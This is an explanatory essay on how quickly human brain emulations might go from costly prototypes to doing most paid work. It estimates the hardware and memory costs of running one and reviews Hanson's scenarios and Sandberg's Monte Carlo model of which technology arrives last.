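# How fast could brain emulations go from costly prototypes to doing most of the world's work?

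## What would have to happen between the first emulation and an economy run by emulations?

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, accurate enough to think, talk and work as that person would. Older texts call it an "upload" or a "bot", and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has written about the subject since the 1990s, calls it an "em". Nobody has built one. Economists are interested because an emulation would be a skilled worker that could be copied like any other computer file. If emulations became cheaper than human workers, factories could produce labour the way they produce machines, and most of the world's work might pass from people to emulations. How long that would take depends a good deal on the point from which it is measured.

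A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation must match them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The survey illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters to employers because much of what makes a skilled worker worth hiring was never written down.

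### The three ingredients

In a talk on the economics of emulation, Hanson said that making an emulation would require fast parallel computers, a way to scan brain tissue in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a good model of every type of brain cell. Each model would describe how a cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its own state.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. In the usual procedure, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

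The cell models would let engineers copy a mind without understanding it. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, provided they know the language it is written in. Neuroscientists do not yet know the brain's equivalent of that language well enough. Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring a neuron's function from its structure an unsolved problem, and electron microscope images show little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts.

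Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that emulating a human brain would take about 20,000 graphics processors, even with the simplest model of each neuron.

No one has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain, so everything that follows is conditional. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, the largest piece of mouse brain that researchers had densely reconstructed was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. Schons explains that the simulation was crude because the team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan.

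Insect emulation is further along. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a fruit-fly model that the company Eon Systems showed in March 2026. Its 139,255 simulated neurons make a virtual body walk and groom itself, but it cannot form memories. A worker that cannot learn would be of little use in most jobs, so this is a large gap even before anyone scales the method up. In November 2026, Stanford researchers announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about the project's feasibility. Schons's optimistic guess for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years.

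### Why copying matters

Each human surgeon takes years to train, but with emulations an employer would pay for the training only once. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson described the likely practice as training a few emulations intensely, then making many copies of the best. He guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. By his figures, wages account for about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for skilled labour would affect nearly every industry.

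Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will probably have to pool data from many brains to make them. A generic emulation would not have a lawyer's or an engineer's training, so someone would have to teach it, assuming it could learn. That would delay the first sales, but it would not make emulations uneconomical, because the cost of the training would be spread over every later copy.

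Copying would also change how an economy grows. A firm that doubles its machines without finding more people to run them gets less than double the output. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argued that this shortage of skilled people limits growth today, and that emulations would end it because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. He concluded that the world economy, which has recently doubled about every fifteen years, might double in a month or less. He was estimating growth in an economy already full of emulations, not the time needed to reach one.

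### Three dates

The first working emulation is a scientific event, which occurs when a model talks sensibly and cooperates, whatever it costs to run. The first break-even point comes when an emulation's running cost in some occupation equals the human wage there. Emulations reach dominance when they do more than half of all paid work, measured in hours of human-equivalent labour. The changeover is the period from the first break-even point to dominance.

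The lengths of the two intervals depend on different things, so one could be long and the other short. Between the first working emulation and break-even, engineers have to bring the cost down. That could take decades if the first emulation costs a thousand times a good salary, or no time if it is cheaper than a person from the start. Between break-even and dominance, manufacturers have to build the hardware for a vast number of copies, and employers have to reorganise work around them.

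Forecasts often don't specify a starting date. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that the em revolution "won't happen soon" but that once it appears "it could happen within just five years". The five years might run from the first working emulation or from the first one worth hiring, and these are very different predictions if the prototype is expensive.

### The break-even condition

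Let C be the cost of hardware rental, power and upkeep for one hour by the clock. Let s be the emulation's speed relative to a human, and w the hourly wage in the occupation. An emulation at speed s gets through s hours of thought in each clock hour, so its running cost per speed-adjusted hour is C/s. It is cheaper than a person when

C/s < w.

This sum excludes the one-time cost of scanning and development. Investors need to recover that cost, but it doesn't affect whether the next hour of work is worth buying.

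In a hypothetical example, an emulation runs at five times human speed and costs $600 per clock hour, so an hour of its thought costs $120. It undercuts a lawyer who earns $150 an hour but is too expensive to replace a programmer who earns $80 or a clerk who earns $25. If the running cost halves every year, it reaches the programmer's wage after seven months and the clerk's after two years and three months. Unless wages changed in the meantime, differences in human pay alone would spread out the changeover, even if every employer switched as soon as emulations became cheaper.

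Without the speed adjustment, a slow emulation can also look cheaper than it is. An emulation that costs $15 per clock hour looks cheaper than the clerk, but if it runs at a tenth of human speed, an hour of its thought costs $150. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects hardware cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Doubling s then doubles C, so the buyer gets the work sooner but pays the same for it.

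An employer has no reason to switch at exact break-even, and Hanson's thresholds are stricter. In his 2008 scenario, described below, sales begin when the running cost is substantially below the wage in some profession. In *Brain emulation economies*, emulations "quickly dominate the economy" once the rent for one is substantially below human subsistence wages, the least a person can live on. Nearly the whole range of human pay lies between these two thresholds.

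Hanson gives a reason to expect the economy to cross that range fast. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he pictured tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. Ordinary machines flood a little of the shore at a time. Emulations would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so for them a great many tasks lie at nearly the same height, and a small further rise in the water would cover them all. The argument is persuasive about which tasks emulations could do, but less so about when they would be cheap enough to do them, because two jobs that an emulation can do equally well may pay very different wages.

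### Measuring dominance

The date at which emulations would be doing most of the world's work depends on whether work is measured by hours, labour income or output. Measured by hours, they could do most of it while humans still greatly outnumbered them. Hanson supposes in *The Age of Em* that emulations might work twelve hours of each subjective day. An emulation running at five times human speed would then do sixty hours of work per calendar day, as much as seven or eight people working eight-hour shifts. Emulations could also come to do more than half of all work without anyone losing a job, if human employment stayed the same and they added a slightly larger amount of new work.

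Emulations could do most of the work well before they earn most of the labour income. Suppose emulations work nine of every ten hours at $5 an hour, and people work the tenth at $60. Emulations then do 90 per cent of the work but earn 43 per cent of the pay, or $45 of every $105.

Forecasts of the share of income going to wages also depend on what counts as wages. Hanson expects wages to take a growing fraction of world income in an emulation economy. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's growth model, machines can do any human task given enough computing, and labour's share of output falls towards zero. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), pay in that model converges on the computing cost of replicating a person's work. The two forecasts probably differ partly because Hanson counts an emulation's earnings as wages, whereas Restrepo's model treats machine work as a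 use of computing.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds that people could keep a lasting share of income if physical tasks, such as moving about and handling objects, need far more computing than mathematics does. This objection is weaker for emulations than for AI that engineers design from scratch. An emulated brain would include the parts that control vision and hand movement, so an emulated plumber would need the same amount of computing as an emulated accountant, although the plumber would also need a body.

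Output is the hardest of the three measures to apply, because machines, buildings and land also contribute to any product, and there is no clean way to separate out the emulations' share. Counting hours worked avoids that problem, but it counts an hour of routine checking the same as an hour of surgery.

### Hanson's two accounts of the sequence

Hanson's 1994 essay predicted "a sharp transition to an upload-dominated world". It supposes that designing an artificial intelligence from scratch proves very hard. Computers reach the power of a human brain first, and neuroscientists then learn to model small brain units well enough to build a whole brain from them. Because uploads could do valuable work, investors could make a great deal of money by funding their creation. Hanson dates the start of the new era to the day that money begins to flow.

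A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for them, if lenders financed the hardware. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied if the copy could repay the loan for its hardware and still have a life worth living. Other uploads may refuse such terms, but a few willing ones would keep making copies until the wage for contract law fell to about the lowest that any one of them would accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of a single person. Hanson also named factors that could slow this growth, including the lack of an ordinary body and the time that people and uploads alike need to learn a new job.

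Much of the sharpness comes from the opening supposition. If powerful computers are already there when the first upload works, the first working emulation and the first break-even point fall close together, and money flows almost at once. In November 2008 Hanson published a second scenario, as a blog post, in which the first emulation may be far too expensive to employ. Its stages run as follows:

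1. Projects start. Once an attempt with a one per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade.
2. One project succeeds at great expense. It produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, and the news draws enormous investment into the race. The leader is unlikely to be much more than a year ahead.
3. The leader and its rivals cut costs. They try many ways to simplify the emulation and check each time that it stays sane.
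4. Sales begin, when the running cost is substantially below the speed-adjusted wage of a profession whose members are available to scan. Acceptance may take months or years.
5. The economy speeds up. Fast emulations go to work on better emulations and better computer chips, manufacturers build as many copies as they can use, and emulations and their owners come to dominate the world economy, which settles into a new and faster rate of growth.

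The first working emulation appears in stage two, the first break-even point comes shortly before stage four, and emulations become dominant during stage five. Both accounts assume that no other kind of AI has reached human level first, which now looks doubtful. Hanson estimated the size of the savings in stage three but not how long the stage would last. He expected engineers to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily, and further savings to become hard to find soon after.

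## What would it cost to run the first human emulation?

The main cost of running an emulation is renting the computers. One can estimate it by multiplying the numbers of neurons and synapses in the brain by the arithmetic and memory a computer needs for each, and then by the price of hardware. The counts are fairly well known, but the computing needed for each neuron or synapse is much less certain, because nobody knows how much biological detail a model must include before it behaves like the person.

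### Counting the operations

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, are harder to count, and Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The most precise estimate is 164 trillion, plus or minus 17 per cent, but it covers only the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The calculations below use 170 trillion for the whole brain, or about 2,000 per neuron.

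A computer moves the model forward in short steps, typically a tenth of a millisecond, so one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. If each step needs *a* operations per neuron and *b* per synapse, an emulation running at human speed needs

(86 billion × *a* + 170 trillion × *b*) × 10,000

operations per second.

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the level of detail. The simplest common neuron model, leaky integrate-and-fire, treats the cell as a leaky store of charge that fires when its voltage passes a threshold. It takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also describes the channels that let charged atoms through the cell membrane, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments with their own voltages, and each compartment takes as much computation as a whole simple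 neuron. The most detailed models simulate the chemicals inside the cell, or even single molecules.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap covered nearly all these levels and estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. AI Impacts (2015), a project that researches the future of AI, quotes the estimates for three levels in between: 10¹⁸ for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that also tracks the cell's chemistry.

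Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed this down to two reference cases. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that weaken with heavy use and recover afterwards. Five compartments may be enough to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body. The roadmap's figure of 10²² was based on roughly 10,000 compartments per neuron, which accounts for much of its difference from theirs.

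In the detailed case, one neuron takes about 3.45 million operations per second, and all the neurons together take 3 × 10¹⁷. A synapse takes only 8 operations per step, or 80,000 per second, but there are so many synapses that together they take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Synapses account for 98 per cent of the arithmetic, so any large reduction must come from them.

### From operations to chips

A convenient unit of hardware is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor that many AI companies use. Its advertised speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it reaches this only in special circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Those circuits are of no use for emulating a brain, because a brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, with each neuron connecting to about 2,000 of the other 86 billion. The chip's general-purpose circuits perform 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the detailed case needs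 about 209,000 chips.

Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI built, delivers only about half to nine-tenths of the computing speed that one emulation needs, even before counting the time spent moving data. The circuits that a brain model can use perform 0.7 to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, depending on numerical precision. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that a human-scale model is within the capabilities of such machines, but they cite the cluster's theoretical speed of over 10²⁰ operations per second.

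Moving data is the worse problem. If each synapse has 16 bytes of data and the computer reads them all 10,000 times a second, it must read 27 billion gigabytes per second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes per second from memory, so the job would take nine million chips. Even if better programming avoided nine-tenths of the traffic, the job would still take 900,000 chips, which would rent for $1.8 million an hour.

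Almost all of this work is wasted. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between one and a few times a second, so a given synapse receives no signal in well over 99.9 per cent of steps. An event-driven program updates the synapse only when a signal arrives, using about 100 operations to calculate how far it has recovered since the last one. At one signal per second, the synapse needs about 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction.

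The saving for the whole brain is much smaller. The voltages inside a detailed neuron change continuously, so the computer must still update every neuron at every step. These updates take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which were 2 per cent of the original total and are 94 per cent of what remains, so the total falls only 44-fold. Graphics processors also handle scattered memory badly, which made event-driven synapses about three times less efficient in one benchmark. Signals must also cross between thousands of chips, and nobody has published measurements of how long this takes on a machine with ten thousand or more. A realistic overall saving is between 10-fold and 50-fold.

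The saving would shrink further if the emulation spent much of its time on tasks, as it would if someone were paying for it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 signals per second or more during tasks.

### Why memory sets the price

Both reference cases leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so the model cannot form lasting memories. Adding simple rules for these changes roughly doubles the arithmetic, to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If event-driven updates cut this 25-fold and half-precision numbers double each chip's speed, about 9,000 H100s could do the arithmetic at human speed.

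But 9,000 chips would not have enough memory to hold the brain. An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer must still store its strength, its recent history and which neurons it connects. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The variables for long-term learning double this to more than 5 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers at half precision cuts the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so this takes roughly 40,000 chips. If the learning variables need full precision, the total is 4.5 petabytes, which takes about 56,000 chips.

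A 2005 simulation shows how much the hardware needed depends on whether the connections between neurons must be stored. Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist, ran a network of 100 billion neurons and about a thousand trillion synapses on 27 ordinary processors. The program regenerated the connections each time it needed them instead of storing them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. An emulation could not use this method even if it ran that slowly, because its connections make it a copy of a particular person and no formula will regenerate them.

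The remaining way to save memory is to delete synapses, many of which are very weak. Dropping enough of the weakest might reduce the data to about 2 petabytes, which gives the central estimate of roughly 20,000 chips. More aggressive pruning might reduce it to 1 petabyte, or roughly 10,000 chips. But nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly after pruning. Without pruning, roughly 40,000 chips is the better estimate.

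Schons also estimates 20,000 processors, but for the simplest kind of neuron. Memory helps explain the agreement. Schons puts the memory for a human-scale model at 1 to 3 petabytes, and 20,000 H100s hold 1.6 petabytes. When memory is the limit, simplifying the neurons does little to reduce the cost, because nearly all the data belongs to the synapses. For the same reason, the cost would be about six times higher if the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses.

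### The price of an hour

At $2 per chip-hour, a typical cloud rate, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 per clock hour, and the full range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000.

The cost of building a supercomputer gives a rough check. The American machine El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for one emulation without pruning. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million. Spread over four years of constant use, that is about $17,000 an hour before electricity and staff, close to the bottom of the range.

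Comparing this price with a wage requires adjusting for how fast the emulation thinks. Its owner rented the 20,000 chips for their memory, so they have spare computing capacity that the emulation can use to think faster. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, the chip has 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves 9 for synapses and messages between chips. At ten times human speed, it has only 10 microseconds, which is too little even to update the neurons.

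An hour of human-equivalent work therefore costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times too expensive. Five times human speed is probably optimistic. If the arithmetic needs 9,000 chips at human speed, as in the central case, then 20,000 chips can run the emulation only a little more than twice as fast. The price is then about $18,000 an hour, or 90 times the professional's wage. Even at $8,000 an hour, a normal working year would cost $16 million. A few executives and athletes earn that much, but there is no mass market for labour at that price.

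The hardware cost of an emulation limited by memory does not rise in proportion to its speed, contrary to what Hanson expects. Slowing the emulation down saves almost nothing, because its synapses take up the same amount of memory at any speed. Speeding it up adds little cost until the processors reach their limit on arithmetic. The first emulations would therefore have a speed at which a given amount of thinking costs least, probably between one and five times the speed of a person.

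### If 10¹⁵ operations are enough

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives a far lower estimate. After consulting more than 30 experts and considering four methods of estimation, Carlsmith concludes in a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. Fifteen H100s can supply that for $30 an hour.

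The low figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is about what an event-driven brain model would need if very simple neurons and synapses were good enough. The numbers above give this total if each synapse receives one signal a second and handles it in three or four operations, and each neuron is of the integrate-and-fire type that needs the least computation, about 5 operations per millisecond. The synapses then need about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and the neurons about 4 × 10¹⁴.

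Other methods give estimates between these and far above them. AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain moves information, then assumed that brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as computers. This gave 0.9 to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, though AI Impacts had not investigated the assumption. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* discusses an estimate of 10²¹ by Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher who considers even that too low. The commentary treats the question as open.

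The following prices are for arithmetic alone, on H100s at $2 an hour, with no allowance for memory.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Chips | Price per clock hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 15 | $30 |
| AI Impacts, from communication | 0.9–33.7 × 10¹⁶ | 130–5,000 | $270–$10,000 |
| 2008 roadmap, simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 | $30,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, detailed case | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 209,000 | $420,000 |
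| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 15 million | $30 million |
| 2008 roadmap, detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | 150 million | $300 million |

There is strong reason to doubt that the first row applies to emulations. If it did, the first one would cost less than many employees, but fifteen H100s hold only 1.2 terabytes, which is less than a hundredth of a byte per synapse. Even one byte per synapse would take 170 terabytes, which requires about 2,100 chips and costs $4,250 an hour. Carlsmith estimated the arithmetic needed to perform tasks. A system could perform those tasks without storing a record of anybody's synapses, but then it would not be an emulation of a particular person.

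Cheaper kinds of memory could narrow the gap. The H100's memory is expensive because it is fast, but an event-driven model reads each synapse only about once a second, so a computer designed for emulation might pair fewer processors with more of a slower, cheaper memory. The $4,250 figure therefore depends as much on the chips AI companies buy as on the brain.

### What would decide between the estimates

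Experiments on small animals could begin to show how much biological detail an emulation needs. Researchers would build several models of the same fish or fly, some with simple neurons and some with detailed ones, and test how well each predicts the real animal's brain activity. If the simple models did as well as the detailed ones, the case for five-compartment neurons would weaken, and the estimated computation could fall towards Carlsmith's figure.

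A test of roughly this kind exists for zebrafish larvae. In ZAPBench, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, a model is given 10 seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons and must predict the next 30 seconds. The recordings sample activity about once per second, which is too slow to show individual nerve signals, and 30 seconds is too short to show whether a model learns properly. A simple model could score well and still be useless as a worker. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also want models tested on how they behave in a virtual body and how they respond when particular neurons are switched on or off.

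Success in a fish would not guarantee success in people, whose neurons are larger and have more elaborate branches. Besides the number of operations, the price of a human emulation depends on how few bytes can describe a synapse and how many synapses a modeller can delete before the emulation stops being the same person, or at least stops doing the job well. These two questions have received less attention than the number of operations, although memory now makes up most of the price.

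### What computers have run so far

Two well-documented simulations at roughly human scale both ran far below human speed. In 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues published a model of the human cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. It had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses. On 82,944 nodes of Japan's K supercomputer, it ran 578 times slower than a real cerebellum. The team tested whether it could reproduce an eye-movement reflex, and its neurons fired at rates within the range seen in animals.

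Fudan University's 2024 whole-brain model is the closer comparison. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, just over a quarter of the number assumed above, and used the simplest kind of neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time at firing rates of 7 to 30 signals per second. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time. It used 14,012 processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each, or less than five bytes per synapse.

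These runs do not refute the estimate of one to five times human speed, but they show how much it depends on assumptions. If the Fudan processors, which were much less capable than H100s, had rented for 50 cents an hour, the model would have cost about $7,000 per hour of running time, and between $455,000 and $830,000 per hour of simulated thought. According to Schons, the model was slow mainly because of the cables between processors, which left the processors waiting for one another's messages. Faster chips alone would not fix this. The estimate of $8,000 to $40,000 depends on event-driven programs that send far fewer messages, running on a larger machine than any used in published tests of such programs.

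Some chips are designed to work this way. Intel's Hala Point system, which Sandia National Laboratories in the United States operates, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain has about 75 times as many neurons and 1,300 times as many synapses, so here too the synapses are harder to fit than the neurons.

### What the price leaves out

The largest omission concerns learning. The estimate includes only simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the signals passing through it. In a living brain, changes that last for days or months also depend on sleep, hormones and the production of new proteins, and nobody knows how much of this a model must track. Storing one more four-byte number per synapse would take 0.68 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 8,500 H100s and add $17,000 an hour. Neuroscientists have identified about 200 chemicals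 involved in changing synapses. Tracking all of them separately would cost over $3 million an hour, although many are probably redundant, and those that change slowly could be kept in cheaper storage. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole regions at once.

An emulation without good learning rules might be cheaper to run, but it would lose track of what it was doing after answering questions for a short while. Its owner could restart it from a saved copy for each brief task, but few jobs consist entirely of such tasks.

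The price also leaves out rest, because it covers an hour of running, whereas a wage covers an hour of work. If an emulation needs to sleep and relax as people do, it still occupies its chips while resting. At Hanson's twelve working hours per subjective day, each hour of work costs as much as two hours of running, and the range becomes $16,000 to $80,000. An employer could avoid part of this cost by starting every shift from the same rested copy, but the copy would not remember earlier shifts.

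The cloud price of $2 should cover electricity and repairs, but it does not cover the engineers who would look after the emulation or the time lost when something breaks. All 20,000 chips have to finish each step together, so if one fails, the whole brain stops, and the 4.3 million neurons on that chip are lost until somebody restores them from a backup. Storing 3.5 petabytes of backups costs only around $100 an hour at ordinary cloud rates.

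An emulation also needs a body or a convincing substitute. Several hundred trillion operations per second would probably be enough to simulate surroundings for all the senses. That would take five or ten H100s, at $10 to $20 an hour, which is negligible if the brain costs $40,000 an hour but adds a third or more to the bill if the brain costs only $30. A physical job would also require a robot, whose price doesn't depend on the cost of simulating the brain.

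## Would the first emulations be expensive at all?

The estimate of about $40,000 an hour covers only the computers needed to run an emulation. It assumes that a scan of a human brain and working models of its cells already exist, but nobody has either. Computers will probably get cheaper while researchers work on both, so the price of the first emulation depends on whether the scan, the models or powerful enough computers come last.

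If computing power is the last requirement to be met, someone will build the first emulation as soon as a rich enough project can afford the hardware. It will use all the computing power its makers can buy, so emulations will be expensive at first. If scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement, computers may by then be so cheap that the first emulation costs less than a human worker.

### Hanson's three cases

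In November 2009, IBM announced that it had simulated a network with more neurons and synapses than a cat's brain. The computer took 500 seconds to simulate five seconds of activity. Hanson then wrote a blog post, *Bad Emulation Advance*, comparing the orders in which the technologies needed for emulation might arrive. He thought IBM's news was big but bad, because he wanted computing power to arrive last.

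Computing improves steadily, and many firms compete to supply it. If computing is the last technology that emulation needs, Hanson expects a gradual and predictable transition. Only expensive emulations would exist at first, and they would take over jobs slowly as their costs fell.

Scanning also improves gradually, but the industry is small, so a surprise investment could speed up progress a lot. Employers might run billions or trillions of copies of the first person scanned, and copies of the first few people might fill most jobs before anyone scanned a hundredth person. Hanson still calls this case fairly gradual, but that describes how the microscopes improve. If computers were already cheap, the economic change could begin abruptly with the first good scan.

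He most fears that cell modelling will come last. A sudden insight could then set off an unexpected transition, with large inequalities of economic and military power between the teams involved, and between emulations' owners and the people they displace. He therefore objected to DARPA, the American defence research agency, spending at least $40 million on a brain-like chip. That sum was too small to change the order in which the technologies arrive by itself, but the same objection applies more strongly to the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into AI, much of which pays for chips.

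### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put numbers on the order of arrival. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each in five steps:

1. Draw the level of biological detail that an emulation needs. The most likely level is near a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour, and the typical error is one level on the scale from the 2008 roadmap. The level determines how many operations per second the emulation takes.
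2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. Draw a future for computing power per dollar, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. The curve eventually flattens. Hardware is ready in the year when the budget first buys enough operations.
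4. Draw a date within the next 30 years for the start of serious scanning research, and a time for that research to succeed. The time averages about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
5. Draw a time for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a running model, counted from the same starting date. Here the standard deviation is 30 years, because nobody can tell in advance what kind of problem this will prove to be.

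The first emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. In 20 per cent of scenarios that never happened, because computers levelled off too soon. In the rest, the median date was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

### Overshoot

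A hardware overhang is computing power already in place beyond what the first emulation needs. Sandberg measures it by "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run when the first emulation works. He chose that amount because an emulation at that price roughly competes with a human worker. The price comes to $29 an hour over four years of constant use, before electricity.

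Let M be the computing power that a dollar buys at the time of arrival, and C the power that one emulation needs. Then

overshoot = 1,000,000 × M / C.

When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the project's budget B buys exactly one emulation, so M × B = C and the overshoot is 1,000,000 / B. Budgets between $1 million and $1 billion therefore put the overshoot between 0.001 and 1. The lower limit reflects Sandberg's choice of budgets, not any property of the brain. A project with $10 billion could start earlier, at an overshoot of 0.0001, and its emulation would cost ten times as much as the most expensive one in the model.

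| Overshoot | Hardware for one emulation | Cost per clock hour over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $1 billion | $29,000 |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $290 |
| 1 | $1 million | $29 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 3 cents |

When scanning or neuroscience is the last piece to arrive, there is no such ceiling. At least half of Sandberg's scenarios have overshoots below 1,000, but a quarter reach several billion or more, and a tenth reach 10¹⁶. With an overshoot of several billion, a million dollars would run about as many emulations as there are people on Earth. These extremes occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computers have improved enormously. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible they are.

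There is good reason to discount them. The model's forecasts for computing in 2100 span 37 orders of magnitude, even after leaving out the most extreme tenth. At the top of that range, one dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second. Sandberg cites a physical estimate that a computer storing each bit in a single atom could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. At that rate, one dollar would have to buy about three billion tonnes of such a computer.

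Overshoot also leaves out electricity. In most of the scenarios, an emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world generated in 2010. Sandberg expects energy to be a real constraint in the early scenarios where hardware is the last requirement to be met, which would make those emulations even more expensive.

### How firm are the shares?

The shares depend heavily on how one extrapolates from the history of computing. In an earlier version of the model, which used data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, hardware was last in only 32 per cent of cases, scanning in 17 per cent and neuroscience in 51 per cent.

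Oddly, the long-run outlook for computers is worse with the Nordhaus data. Hardware never becomes good enough in 51 per cent of those scenarios, and the shares seem to count only the scenarios that succeed. If we also count the failures as cases where hardware was the main obstacle, hardware accounts for about two-thirds of all scenarios with either dataset. The datasets still differ in how often hardware eventually becomes good enough.

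Sandberg also tried a pure exponential curve, which never flattens but rises more slowly than computing has since 2000. With that curve, hardware was usually the last requirement to be met, the median date moved to 2115, and overshoots were mild. A steeper exponential would have the opposite effect, and the bottleneck would usually be scanning or neuroscience.

Sandberg tells readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses. The formula for overshoot is more useful than the percentages. By this formula, the first emulation could cost anything from a thousand times too much to almost nothing, depending on how far computing has improved beyond the point where one project can afford an emulation.

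### Does a late arrival mean a sharp one?

The idea of an overhang came from a debate about AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a common argument that human-level AI will exist before 2060. It assumes that cheap computers as powerful as the brain will arrive within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI will follow within another two decades. Critics usually dispute the second assumption, because people could have powerful enough computers without knowing how to program them.

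Sandberg's summary of the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explores what follows if the critics are right. Software may depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot replace a thousand people working for ten. Meanwhile the hardware keeps improving, so when the program works, its owners can immediately run many copies or very fast ones.

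If the software is easy, by contrast, the first human-level program will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little spare capacity for copies, so growth will at first be no faster than that of hardware. The later the program arrives, the more sudden the transition will be. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth, and he noted that emulations would have the same hardware overhang if neuroscience delayed them.

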